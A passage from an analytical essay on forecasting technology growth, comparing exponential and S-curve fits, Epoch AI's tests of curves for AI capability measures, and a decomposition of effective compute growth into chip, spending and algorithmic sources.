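The model is most likely to fail when the drift changes. If transistors stopped getting cheaper for ten years, as imec's roadmap and past increases in the cost of silicon suggest they might, the result would be more than four standard deviations from the forecast, even using the wider band. The model gives this a chance of well under one in a thousand. Some of the 53 technologies did have sudden changes in trend, and the measured errors include their effect, but an average over many technologies contains no information about the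 physical limits of one. For transistor prices over the next decade, the engineering evidence deserves more weight than the band.

### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

More data from the early years of a trend would not reveal a coming ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years. An S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of L follows the equation

x = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t/2))

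The table compares the exponential with two such S-curves.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 91,294 | 999 |

After ten years and five doublings, the three curves are within about 3% of each other, which is less than the error in most measurements of computing. By year 40, the exponential is about a thousand times as high as the lower curve. Independent evidence about the ceiling, such as a physical limit on energy use or a proven lower bound on an algorithm's steps, would help a forecaster choose between the curves, but a better fit to the first ten years would not.

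Several curves can fit the data even when growth has visibly slowed. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* considers growth in several phases, each with its own S-curve. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, proposes a curve in which growth keeps slowing but density never reaches a ceiling. In his formula, the logarithm of transistor density is proportional to x/ln x plus a constant, where x is the number of years since 1943. He reports that it fits recent data better than a straight line, and bets that it will hold for another 20 years. But growth slows very little under this formula. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the doubling time in 2022 would be only 2.3 years, whereas Zhang puts it at more than three.

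Extending the earlier trend in AI capability, by contrast, would have underestimated recent progress. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before that, and dated the acceleration to April 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves as predictors of four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Their main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead.

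On the three measures that had accelerated, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that kept accelerating did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, which tests coding with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, though that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

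None of the eight candidates was an S-curve, so the test could not show whether progress would level off. The first ten years of the table suggest that a six-month forecast would hardly have helped to show this even if an S-curve had been included.

### Multiplying the current rates

Another way to forecast is to split the growth into its sources and ask what happens if each one stops. At recent rates, AI chips' performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and spending on them grows 1.68-fold, so physical computation grows about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grows perhaps sixfold a year, a central figure from a wide range of estimates. Effective compute, the product of all three, grows 15-fold a year.

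The table removes the sources one at a time. In the second case, chips stop delivering more computation per dollar. In the third, spending growth also slows to 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows. The "independent" column keeps algorithmic progress at sixfold in every case. The "tied" columns follow the compute-slowdown model, in which algorithms improve through experiments and algorithmic doublings per year fall in proportion to yearly doublings of physical computation.

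| Case | Physical computation, yearly growth | Total if algorithms are independent | Algorithms if tied to compute | Total if algorithms are tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources continue | 2.5-fold | 15-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold |
| No gains from chips | 1.68-fold | 10-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.6-fold |
| No gains from chips, slow spending | 1.03-fold | 6.2-fold | 1.06-fold | 1.09-fold |

The tied figure for the second case comes from counting doublings. Physical computation now doubles 1.32 times a year, and without better chips it would double 0.75 times, or 57% as often. Sixfold growth in algorithms is 2.58 doublings, and 57% of that is 1.46 doublings, or 2.8-fold growth. Multiplying this by the 1.68-fold growth in physical computation without better chips gives 4.6.

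In the third case, effective compute still doubles every four and a half months if algorithmic progress is independent of computing power, but only about every eight years if it is tied to computing power. Lowering the rate of algorithmic progress from sixfold to threefold a year matters much less than the choice between these assumptions. Effective compute would then grow 3.1-fold a year under the first and 1.07-fold under the second.

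Neither column is a forecast. The independent column leaves out the experiments that researchers need. The tied column describes the long run and leaves out any gain from more or better research labour, including AI labour, so the slowdown could take years to appear in full and might be milder. The third case also assumes that chips stop improving, whereas the evidence points to slower improvement. If chips kept improving 1.32-fold a year while spending grew 3%, effective compute would grow about 8-fold a year with independent algorithms and 2.5-fold with tied ones.
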